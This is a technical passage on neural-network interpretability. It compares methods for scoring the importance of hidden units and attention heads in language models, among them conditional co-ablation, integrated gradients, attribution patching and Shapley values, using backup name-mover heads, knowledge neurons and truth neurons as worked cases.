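The heads' direct contributions change much more than the margin does. The name movers had been contributing 2.52 logits directly. Removing them raised the documented backups' contribution from 0.57 to 1.68 and that of all the other heads from −0.77 to 0.39. These other heads, which include the negative name movers, therefore supplied about half of the compensation.

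The method takes a set *S* of heads that the investigator has already identified and measures every other head *u* twice:

score(*u*) = size of the effect of removing *u* when *S* is gone − size of the effect of removing *u* when *S* is present

Removing a head changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary. The "size" is the variance of those changes, weighted by the probabilities the intact model gave the tokens and averaged over prompts. Subtracting one size from the other removes any importance the head already had.

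The example networks show that the score distinguishes redundancy from correlation. Let A be the removed set, and let the effect size be the squared change in output. In example network 1, removing B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 1 once A is gone, so B scores 1. Removing C has an effect of 0.4 in both cases, so C scores 0. In example network 2, removing B never changes the output, so B scores 0 even though it is perfectly correlated with A. The score cannot identify which of two redundant units is the backup, because in network 1, A also scores 1 when B is removed first.

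Gong and colleagues prove that the difference between the two signed effects equals the sum of all interactions between *u* and the members of *S*, including those that appear only when two or three members are missing at once. Scoring the 141 candidate heads takes 283 runs of the prompt set, while testing each candidate against each name mover separately takes 567 and misses those higher-order interactions.

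### Why scores from the intact model can fail

The case for measuring twice rests on a short proof. Let *q* be 1 while the primary unit is present and 0 once it is removed. Let *b* be the activation of a backup unit, and let the output be

*y* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*

Suppose the model also has an irrelevant unit, which the output does not use, and that this unit and the backup both have activation 1. In the intact model *q* is 1, so *y* is 1 whatever the value of *b*. Removing either unit therefore has no effect on the output, and both have a gradient of zero. Any score computed only from activation, removal effect and gradient must rate the two units equally. Once the primary unit is removed, *y* equals *b*, so removing the backup changes the output from 1 to 0, while removing the irrelevant unit still has no effect.

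The proof does not rule out every analysis of an intact model. Inspecting the weights would show that the output uses one unit and not the other. Attention patterns also help in GPT-2 small, where, before anything is removed, the documented backups attend to the correct name about six times as strongly as other heads do. Checking attention this way requires already knowing how the task works, whereas conditional co-ablation requires only the set *S*.

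### How well the method finds the backups

Gong and colleagues tested their ranking against the eight backups listed by Wang and colleagues. Pairing each backup with each of the other 133 candidates gives 1,064 pairs, and their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the fraction of these pairs in which the backup ranks higher. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

| Ranking | What it measures | ROC-AUC |
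|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (gradients along a path) | intact model | 0.581 |
| single ablation | intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP* GradDrop (a corrected gradient method) | intact model | 0.665 |
| size of removal effect | model without name movers | 0.758 |
| conditional co-ablation | difference between the two | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states matters more than how effects are measured. When the researchers computed the AtP* GradDrop score in both states and subtracted one from the other, it reached 0.938.

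The ROC-AUC is 0.941 despite many errors at the top of the list, because a backup in twentieth place still outranks most of the 133 other heads and so lowers the score only slightly. Only four of the eight documented backups ranked in the top eight, so an auditor who inspected just those eight heads would miss the other four.

The backups gain influence when the name movers in particular are missing. To test whether late heads instead gain influence whenever the model suffers enough damage, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the answer margin and change in the output. When they used these sets as *S* in place of the name movers, they recovered the backups with a ROC-AUC of only about 0.40.

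The test is also somewhat circular. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by measuring heads after removing the name movers, which favors methods that do the same. A score that closely copies the original procedure reached 0.971. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference list without removing anything, using attention patterns, copying ability and small direct contributions. On this list, their method scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444. This is reassuring, although the list has only five heads, three of which were on the original one.

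Preventing the repair gives better evidence. The researchers removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the documented backups instead. Some of the highly ranked heads missing from the original list may therefore contribute to the repair.

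The advantage is less clear in eight other models, where the researchers removed four heads that continue repeated sequences, along with ten more heads chosen by each method. Conditional co-ablation did more damage than random choice in all eight. But averaged over model families, AtP* GradDrop applied to the intact model did slightly better, with 6.9 times the damage of random choice, compared with 6.7 times for conditional co-ablation.

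### The dose account

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later units already counteract an earlier unit's signal in the intact model, and that ablating the earlier unit only removes this opposition. On their account, nothing switches on when the name movers are ablated, contrary to what the term "dormant backup" suggests.

To test this, they adjusted the signal gradually. Their main task asks a model whether a statement is true or false, and pairs each statement with a version that has the opposite answer. In each of four models from different families, they identified one or two neurons, the core, that carry just over half of the total effect on the verdict. If a core neuron has activation *a* on a prompt and *a*′ on its partner, setting it to *v* gives

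dose = (2*v* − *a* − *a*′) / (*a* − *a*′)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it midway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. If *a* is 3 and *a*′ is 1, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which goes beyond a full swap. If *a*′ were 2, zeroing it would be a dose of −5. Zeroing a neuron on many prompts therefore applies a different dose on each one.

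At every dose, the researchers measured how much a later unit supports the correct verdict, by replacing its activation with its value on the partner prompt and recording how far the margin fell. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

*E*(dose) = own + gain × dose

The constant "own" is the part of a unit's contribution that does not depend on the core. The gain is how much the contribution changes with the core's signal. A unit with a negative gain is a counterweight, and one with a positive gain is a relay.

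One neuron in layer 38 of Google's Gemma-2-9B has a gain of −0.73 and, averaged over true and false statements, an own contribution of −0.22. It contributes about 0.95 logits against the correct verdict in the intact model, 0.22 against it at the midpoint, and 0.51 toward it after a full swap. A single fixed gain describes the whole change, although someone who saw only the intact model and the full swap might say that the neuron had begun to compensate for the swap.

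Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line to 81 directions, meaning neurons or other fixed patterns that a component writes to the residual stream. The gain differed reliably from zero in 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions may not hold for other directions, because the team chose ones whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The lines also predicted responses at doses left out of the fit, explaining 65 to 91% of the variance depending on the model. But those doses lay between the fitted ones, and a slightly curved line predicted the responses better. The response was smooth and roughly linear between −1 and 1, and levelled off below −1.

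In GPT-2 small, the researchers used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped the two names to make partner prompts. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, all with negative gains. The negative name mover 10.7 had by far the largest gain in magnitude, at −0.89, and the next largest was −0.13.

This is weaker evidence about the backups than "seven of ten" suggests. Only four of Wang and colleagues' eight backups are among the seven. Two more, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response. The last two, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as the core and cannot receive its output. (The other three of the seven are 10.7, name mover 10.0 and head 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues list as a backup although it is not one of the original eight.)

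### Recruitment or release

The two accounts are more compatible than their vocabulary suggests. A unit with a negative gain need not oppose the answer in the intact model. A head that contributes 0.1 at dose 1 and 0.2 at dose 0 has a gain of −0.1, so it is both a counterweight by definition and a backup in the ordinary sense. Even the fully dormant unit in Gong and colleagues' proof fits the law. Its contribution is 1 − *q*, a straight line with an own contribution of 1 and a gain of −1. These two terms cancel when the primary unit is fully on.

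They conflict over what happens between full strength and complete removal. A unit that switches on should stay at its resting contribution until the primary signal drops below some level. A unit with a fixed gain should respond from the first small reduction. Example network 1 contains both patterns:

| Strength of the unit being turned down | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
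| Contribution of B as A is turned down | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Contribution of A as B is turned down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

B responds in proportion, but A does not respond until B falls below half strength, because B's larger weight keeps the first term at its cap until then. Complete removal gives the same result in both rows, so ordinary ablation does not reveal this difference.

Gong and colleagues ran a partial removal, and its result favours the dose account. As they turned the three name movers down in steps of a quarter, the average damage from also removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The rise is almost linear, with no sign of a threshold. But these figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and they could rise just as steadily if each head switched on at a different level on each prompt.

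The two papers report conflicting results for head 10.6. Gong and colleagues present it as a concrete example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they remove the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues find a gain indistinguishable from zero. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Gong and colleagues zero three heads and measure the direct contribution, while Ahmad and colleagues adjust two heads and measure the total effect. Also, a swapped name mover still writes a name, though the wrong one. A head that responds to whether a name has been written, regardless of which name, would react to zeroing but hardly to a swap. Rushing and Nanda had speculated about such a signal, from which later heads could detect that the copying is done.

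A decisive test would turn down all three name movers in small steps, once towards zero and once towards their values on the partner prompt, and plot each backup's response on individual prompts. A straight line on each prompt would indicate a fixed gain, in which case small adjustments within the normal range are enough to expose backups. A flat stretch followed by a rise would indicate a threshold, and an investigator would have to remove most of the name movers' signal before the backups responded.

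Under the dose account, conditional co-ablation also misses heads that oppose the output less after the removal. Suppose a head contributes −2 before the removal and −1 after it. This change raises the output by 1, but the head's squared effect falls from 4 to 1, so its score is −3. The method gives high scores to heads whose effects grow and ranks this head near the bottom, although both kinds of change repair the output.

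### Repair in other models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, a November 2026 study of model compression, measured the two kinds of repair separately. They used the same name-completion task in larger models and split the result of damaging the name-copying heads as follows:

loss in margin = lost direct contribution − released suppression − response of other components − effect of normalisation

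Released suppression occurs when heads that lower the answer's logit, such as 10.7, weaken. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten name-copying heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from released suppression and 0.51 from other components. Those other components could include unidentified suppressors, since the category covers everything except the damaged heads and the identified suppressors.

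The mixture varies greatly even within one family. These are results for three sizes of Pythia, a set of models trained on the same data in the same order, after damage of similar size:

| | 410 million parameters | 1 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost direct contribution | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Released suppression | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Response of other heads | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
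| Response of MLPs | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Effect of normalisation | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss in margin | −0.07 | −0.23 | 0.58 |

A negative loss means the margin ended up higher than before the damage. Released suppression accounts for most of the repair in the smallest model and none in the next largest, where other heads more than replace what was lost. The largest model recovers only about a third of what was lost, partly because its suppressing heads lower the intact margin by about 5%, compared with 25% in the smallest model, which leaves less suppression to release. Its backup heads still matter, since preventing a selected group of them from responding lowered the margin by another 0.30 logits.

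Gupta and colleagues also blocked the name-copying heads' output from reaching selected later heads but left it available to the rest of the network. The suppressing heads then suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly changed. The dose account fits the suppressing heads well, since they seem to respond to the signal itself. The backup heads seem to respond to changes elsewhere in the computation. This suggests that the two groups respond through different mechanisms, but it does not refute a fixed gain, because Ahmad and colleagues' measure includes indirect routes.

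Repair also occurs when heads are damaged but not removed. Storing the weights of ten name-copying heads in Pythia-410M at low precision, with deliberately poor settings, reduced the heads' direct contribution by 1.70 logits but the margin by only 0.54. In a comparison across model sizes with better settings, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest. On this task, removal scores therefore understate the contribution of the name-copying heads much more in small models than in large ones, and the size of the error in GPT-2 small is a poor guide to the error in other models.

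## Scoring a unit by gradients along a path

Removing units one at a time takes one run per unit, and a large model has far too many units for that. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 1,024-token prompt to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient of the output with respect to all these activations in one backward pass.

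The main advantage of gradient methods is speed, but integrated gradients (IG) also give scores that always add up to the change in output between a baseline and the actual state, so each score can be read as a share of that change. In example network 1, by contrast, the removal scores add up to 0.4 and the restoration scores to 2.4, while the output is 1.4.

### Why a plain gradient reads zero

When all three units of example network 1 are on, the sum inside the bracket is far above the cap. A small change in *a* or *b* therefore does not change the output, so both gradients are zero. Multiplying gradient by activation gives A, B and C scores of 0, 0 and 0.4, the same scores that zero ablation gives.

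A plain gradient can also be zero for a unit whose removal would change the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The gradient therefore violates their requirement that if two states differ in only one variable and their outputs differ, that variable must get a non-zero score.

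Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that gradient times activation can also overstate a unit's contribution. Suppose the output is max(0, *h* − 1) and *h* is 1.1. The output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation is 1.1, eleven times the output.

### Deriving integrated gradients

The remedy is to add up gradients all the way from the baseline to the actual state. Let *F*(*h*) be the output as a function of a layer's activations, and let *h*⁰ be their baseline values. Move every activation along a straight line, *h*(*t*) = *h*⁰ + *t*(*h* − *h*⁰), with *t* running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

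d*F*/d*t* = Σ (*hᵢ* − *hᵢ*⁰) × ∂*F*/∂*hᵢ*

Integrating the left side over *t* gives *F*(*h*) − *F*(*h*⁰). Integrating the right side gives one term per unit, and that term is the unit's score:

IG*ᵢ* = (*hᵢ* − *hᵢ*⁰) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*hᵢ* d*t*, with the gradient taken at *h*(*t*)

The scores therefore sum to *F*(*h*) − *F*(*h*⁰), a property called completeness. It holds even if the function has corners, as example network 1 does at its cap.

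If the path for that network starts from zero, then *a* = *b* = *c* = *t* along it. The sum inside the bracket is 3*t*, which reaches the cap when *t* is 1/3. The gradient is 1 for A and 2 for B up to that point, and 0 for both afterwards. A therefore gets 1/3, B gets 2/3 and C gets 0.4, for a total of 1.4.

Unlike removal, IG gives credit to both redundant units. But B outranks A although either alone is enough, and A now ranks below C, even though A alone could supply 1 and C supplies only 0.4. The order of A and B reflects B's larger weight, but the difference in weight never affects the output when units are only ever on or off.

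A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points along the path, usually 20 to 300 according to Sundararajan and colleagues. Too few points can change the ranking. With five, at *t* = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, only the first point comes before the cap, so A gets 0.2, and B and C tie at 0.4. Checking completeness reveals this error, since the scores add up to 1.0 instead of 1.4.

### The path decides how redundant units share credit

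The same chain rule gives scores that add up correctly along any curve from the baseline to the actual state, not only a straight line. Suppose the path switches A on completely before it moves B. A then takes the first term from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit for it, because the term is already at its cap when B comes on.

| Path from all off to all on | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three rise together | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
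| A, then B, then C | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B, then A, then C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| A to one half, then B, then the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The scores in the table follow a simple rule. As long as activations only rise, A's score is its value when the bracket reaches 1, and B gets the rest. Different paths can split the credit in any proportion, and every split satisfies completeness. The path affects the scores only where units interact. In example network 2, every path gives 2, 0 and 1.5 because the gradients are constant.

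Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with a theorem. Call two variables symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output. Among methods that follow a single path, IG on the straight line is the only one that always gives equal scores to symmetric variables with equal values and equal baselines. The theorem does not settle the case of A and B, which have different weights. If activations can only be 0 or 1, A and B are symmetric, and IG scores them differently only because its path passes through states such as *a* = *b* = 0.2, which the network never reaches. For min(*x*₁, *x*₂) with values 1 and 3, IG gives all the credit to *x*₁, while averaging over both switching orders gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

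The baseline matters as much as the path. If the path for example network 1 starts from the average activations, the first term stays at its cap throughout, so A and B get zero and C gets 0.2, as under mean ablation. These scores are complete because they add up to the change in the output, which is only 0.2.

In a real model it can be hard to find a baseline that removes the signal. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2024) tested four candidate baselines on a model that judges whether a passage is relevant to a search query. For each baseline, the paper reports the probability of "relevant" minus the probability of "not relevant", averaged over 1,000 examples. A neutral baseline would give 0.

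| Input | Average difference |
|---|---|
| original | 1 |
| query replaced by padding | 1 |
| query replaced by zeros | 1 |
| everything replaced by zeros | 0.67 |
| everything replaced by padding | 0.21 |

Erasing the query did not lower the model's confidence, so integrated gradients scores from that baseline would sum to roughly zero. The team used full padding as the baseline instead, but this still leaves a fifth of the signal unexplained.

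### Neuron conductance

The paths above run through the activations of the layer itself. Dhamdhere and colleagues instead move the network's *input* in a straight line from a baseline *x*⁰ to the actual *x*, and let the hidden units follow wherever the earlier layers take them. Their score for a hidden unit *h*, its conductance, is the part of the inputs' integrated gradients that flows through it:

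conductance = Σ (*xⱼ* − *xⱼ*⁰) × ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*h*) × (∂*h*/∂*xⱼ*) d*t*

where the sum runs over the inputs. The conductances of a layer add up to the change in output if everything passes through that layer. A transformer's MLP neurons do not meet this condition, since the residual stream carries information around them.

Computing this formula directly is slow, because it needs the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut. On a straight line, *xⱼ* − *xⱼ*⁰ is just the rate d*xⱼ*/d*t*. Move the sum inside the integral, and the chain rule collapses it:

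Σ (∂*h*/∂*xⱼ*) × (d*xⱼ*/d*t*) = d*h*/d*t*

so that

conductance = ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*h*) × (d*h*/d*t*) d*t*

Conductance is a path integral over the hidden layer, along the curve that the layer's activations trace as the input changes. Conductance and IG on a layer are therefore the same method with different paths. Conductance can be computed by running the network at successive points on the input line, multiplying each unit's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous point, and adding the products for each unit.

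The choice of path can reverse a ranking. Suppose A and B in example network 1 both depend on one input *x*, with *a* = *x* and *b* = max(0, 2*x* − 1). Both are 0 when *x* is 0 and 1 when *x* is 1, so a straight line through the layer still gives A 0.33 and B 0.67. On the input path, B stays at 0 until *x* is 0.5, and the bracket reaches 1 when *x* is 0.6. At that point A's score is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. Conductance favours the unit that responds earlier as the input increases, so its scores depend on the layers before the units as well as those after them.

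Evidence on how well conductance works in practice is mixed. In an image classifier, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that deleting the filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places) with the highest conductance changed the predicted label after an average of 3.7 deletions. But conductance correlated at 0.79 with the effect of removing single filters, while gradient times activation reached 0.92. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this comparison biased, since removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues removed groups of neurons from a digit classifier and compared the effect with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second layer, the mean error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for a single gradient multiplied by the change in activation, so integrating did not improve accuracy there. They warn against expecting the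 same on other networks.

### Attribution patching

A path can also change a single unit while all the others stay fixed. Completeness then applies to that unit alone, so its integrated gradient exactly equals its removal or patching score. In example network 1, the scores of A and B are zero again.

Attribution patching approximates this integral with one gradient. It assumes that the gradient on the clean input *x* stays the same all the way to the unit's value on the corrupted input *x*′:

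estimated removal score = (*hᵢ*(*x*) − *hᵢ*(*x*′)) × ∂*y*/∂*hᵢ*, with the gradient taken at *x*

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all units together. In the restoring direction on example network 1, starting with all units off, the estimated scores for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0.4. Exact restoration gives 1, 1 and 0.4, so the estimate wrongly puts B above A because it overshoots the cap.

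Kramár and colleagues looked for units that score high under patching but low under attribution patching, and found two causes. One is saturation, especially in attention. An attention head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at other positions, then uses a softmax to turn the results into attention weights. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, a small change in the query barely changes it, although replacing the whole query might change where the head attends. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly with the new query or key and using gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

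The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a unit adds 10 to the output directly and later layers respond by subtracting 9.5, so the true effect is 0.5. If the gradient overstates that response by 5%, the estimate is 10 − 9.975 = 0.025, a twentieth of the true effect. GradDrop reduces this error by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. The terms cancel less completely when some of the opposing routes are blocked. Together the two repairs make up AtP\*. Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when scores are averaged over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for neurons in that setting.

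These repairs bring the estimate closer to the patching result, but patching itself understates a unit's importance when later layers compensate for its loss. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this and expect GradDrop to help somewhat. In the intact GPT-2 small, however, GradDrop did little to expose the backup heads.

### Correcting for curvature

More recent work suggests that the main source of error lies elsewhere. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, a June 2026 paper, write the error as

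error = ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + smaller terms

where *δ* is the change in the unit's activation and *H* the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. This curvature comes from the whole network after the unit. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the unit's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it (*r* = 0.04). The correction term takes one more backward pass, and for large changes the calculation can be split into several steps.

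They measured the average error on the five components with the largest patching effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | IG, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name completion | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, name completion | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
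| Llama-3.1-8B, name completion | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |

Integrated gradients (IG) here moves one head at a time, which would take about 25 days on one GPU per task for the largest model. In GPT-2, one head that helps detect repeated names ranked 7th by patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th. The factual-recall row is less encouraging, with an error of 40%. In theory the single-head integral equals the patching effect, so either ten steps were too few or the two measurements differed in some other way.

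None of this helps with redundant units. The correction is meant to estimate the effect of patching one unit, which is zero for A and B. It would not recover their joint effect either, because the second derivatives are zero on the flat part of the cap. In smooth networks, further second-derivative terms describe how pairs of units interact, but Zhang and Wang leave them out because calculating them for every pair would take too much compute.

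### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared these methods on four language models. Most of the methods score edges, the connections between components. The test keeps the highest-scoring edges, patches all the others with values from a second input, and checks how much of the intact model's preference for the right answer survives:

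faithfulness = (kept edges − nothing kept) / (full model − nothing kept)

where each term is a logit gap. They repeat this for ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The final score is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so 0 is perfect, and random rankings score about 0.7.

The benchmark includes two versions of attribution patching with IG, both with five steps. One moves the model's input, and the other moves the activations of each layer in turn, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the input version does best overall, but its lead over plain attribution patching is small. Averaged over the eleven combinations of model and task, the area is 0.068 for the input version, 0.075 for plain attribution patching and 0.095 for the activation version. Plain attribution patching is slightly ahead if we leave out name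 completion in Qwen-2.5, where it scored 0.15 and the input version scored 0.02.

Integration helps more consistently when the methods score whole components, which is closer to ranking hidden units. For components, it improved ten of the eleven results and lowered the average area from 0.39 to 0.32. These areas are larger partly because keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing edges.

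Exact patching of each edge did not always give the best result, even though the gradient methods only approximate it. It scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5 for the same task. Because it was slow, the team had to use fewer examples, which may partly explain these results. They also point out that exact patching tests one edge at a time, while the benchmark removes many together.

### Knowledge neurons

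Some of the best-known claims about individual neurons rely on IG. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used it in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* to find neurons in BERT that express particular facts. They wrote each of 27,738 facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, as several fill-in-the-blank prompts. For each prompt, they used IG with a zero baseline and 20 steps to score the MLP neurons by their effect on the probability of the right answer, and kept those with at least a fifth of the top score. They then kept only neurons that recurred in most prompts for the same fact, which left about four per fact.

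Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen by activation alone had almost no effect. Two facts of different kinds shared 0.09 neurons on average, so the method picks out something specific to each fact. Still, most of the probability remained when all the neurons that supposedly express the fact were set to zero.

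It is not entirely clear what the scores measure. In the published formula, one neuron's activation varies while the rest stay fixed, which would make the score equal to the effect of zeroing that neuron. But BERT has 36,864 MLP neurons, and varying each one separately over 20 steps on nine prompts would take 6.6 million gradient computations, which seems too many for the 13.3 seconds per fact that Dai and colleagues report. They probably varied many neurons at once, in which case redundant neurons would share credit along the joint path instead of each getting zero.

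### Degenerate knowledge neurons

Redundancy could explain why so much of the probability remains. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for sets of neurons in which suppressing some members changes little but suppressing all of them loses the fact. They borrowed the word "degenerate" from biology because each neuron may also store other facts and so cannot simply be deleted. Testing every subset would have taken too much computation, so they used IG to find candidates, kept those whose removal alone had little effect, and tested these in pairs. This search excluded any neuron with a low IG score, even if it would have compensated for the removal of others.

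As the baseline for their IG scores, they also used each neuron's activation when a mask or an end-of-text marker replaced one word of the prompt, instead of zero. They measured success by comparing the effect of editing the neurons on the intended fact with the effect on an unrelated one. In two multilingual models, this measure rose by 2% and 8% on English prompts and by 84% and 44% on Chinese prompts. They introduced separate thresholds for each language at the same time, so the new baseline may account for only part of the increase.

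The pairs did not hold up well in the team's own follow-up. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, grouped neurons by the strength of the connections between them, which allows sets of any size, and kept groups that could each express the fact alone. They then suppressed the groups in every combination in GPT-2:

| How they formed the groups | Fall in probability, some groups suppressed | All groups suppressed |
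|---|---|---|
| pairs from the 2023 method | −0.8% | 0.9% |
| K-means, a standard clustering method | 34.4% | 38.9% |
| connection strength | 9.3% | 55.6% |

Suppressing both members of a 2023 pair hardly affected the answer, so those pairs show no redundancy in this test. The groups based on connection strength do, because the probability stays fairly high while one group remains and drops sharply when the last one is suppressed. Part of this contrast comes from selection, since the method keeps only groups that pass a test of whether they are sufficient alone. Even so, the effect of removing any one group would badly understate their combined effect.

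A fact may also be spread across too many neurons for a short list to capture. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared knowledge neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a longer list of mostly inactive features. In Gemma-2 models, switching off the features most active on a fact lowered the probability of the answer by about 85%, nearly twice as much as switching off the neurons. The comparison somewhat favours features, because the experiment replaces the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and any flaw in that reconstruction lowers the probability further.

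### Truth neurons

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, applied IG to a broader behaviour, answering truthfully. They gave six models questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question had two answers, labelled A and B, one true and one false. For each neuron, they subtracted the IG score for the probability of the false answer's letter from the score for the true answer's letter. They used only questions that the model answered correctly, and kept neurons that stood out on at least 40% of them. They chose the neurons on half of the questions and tested on the other half whether the difference in scores was reliably positive.

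They then set the selected neurons to zero and, as a control, the same number of random ones. These are the results for three of the six models:

| Model | Neurons | Accuracy before | Random neurons off | Truth neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2% | 62.1% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7% | 65.9% | 58.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8% | 51.4% | 49.4% |

Accuracy also fell on two other question sets, so the neurons are not specific to TruthfulQA. Llama's fall to 43% is striking for so few neurons but hard to interpret, because a model that had only lost the ability to distinguish true answers from false ones should still score 50% by guessing between two answers. OLMo-2-7B was already guessing before the intervention, which makes it doubtful that its 655 neurons encode truthfulness.

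The size of each set is also partly a choice. Li and colleagues tuned the selection threshold by hand for each model, because a strict threshold left too few neurons to affect accuracy and a loose one damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. Random neurons are also a weak control, because neurons with high IG scores influence the answer by construction and most random neurons do not. A harder test would switch off neurons that affect the answer just as strongly but favour the true and false options equally.

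## Scoring a unit by Shapley values

Integrated gradients (IG) divide the whole output of example network 1 among its units but give B twice as much credit as A, because the path runs through half-active states that never occur. Shapley values divide the same total using only states in which each unit is fully on or fully off. A unit's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the output when it turns on, averaged over all the orders in which the units could turn on.

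This averaging guarantees that interchangeable units get equal credit. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) argues for it using the example of two collinear variables that each predict an outcome. Earlier measures, which compare predictions with and without a variable, give both zero, while Shapley values give both the same positive score.

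### The formula and its axioms

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game. Such a game has a set *N* of *n* players and a value function *v*, where *v*(*S*) is the payoff that a coalition *S* earns without the other players. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work.

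When the players are hidden units, *v*(*S*) is the network's output with the units in *S* at their actual activations and all the others at baseline values. (How to fill in the absent units is a separate dispute.) The output can be a logit gap on one prompt or the accuracy over a whole dataset. The Shapley value of unit *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

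where the sum runs over every coalition *S* that does not contain *i*. The weight in the first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), the difference between all units on and all units off.
- Symmetry: two units get equal scores if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
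- Null player: a unit that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
- Additivity: if *v* is the sum of two value functions, each unit's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, write out the uniqueness proof for neurons, and the proof also shows how the method treats redundancy. They break the value function into pieces, one for each set *R* of units, such that a piece *c*(*R*) counts only when every member of *R* is on. Units outside *R* add nothing to that piece, so they get none of it. Its members are interchangeable, so each gets *c*(*R*)/|*R*|. By additivity, a unit's total score is then

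φ*ᵢ* = Σ *c*(*R*)/|*R*|, summed over the sets *R* that contain *i*

A piece with one unit is what that unit adds alone, and a piece with several units is the interaction among them, which is negative for a pair of redundant units.

SHAP applies the Shapley value to a model's prediction by treating the input features as players in a game. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in 2017, along with several procedures for estimating the resulting scores. Chen, Covert and colleagues count 24 algorithms for Shapley-based attribution, which differ in how they remove a feature and how they avoid evaluating every coalition. Two SHAP rankings can therefore disagree because of estimation error or because they describe different games, and more computation removes only the estimation error.

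### Shapley values for the example networks

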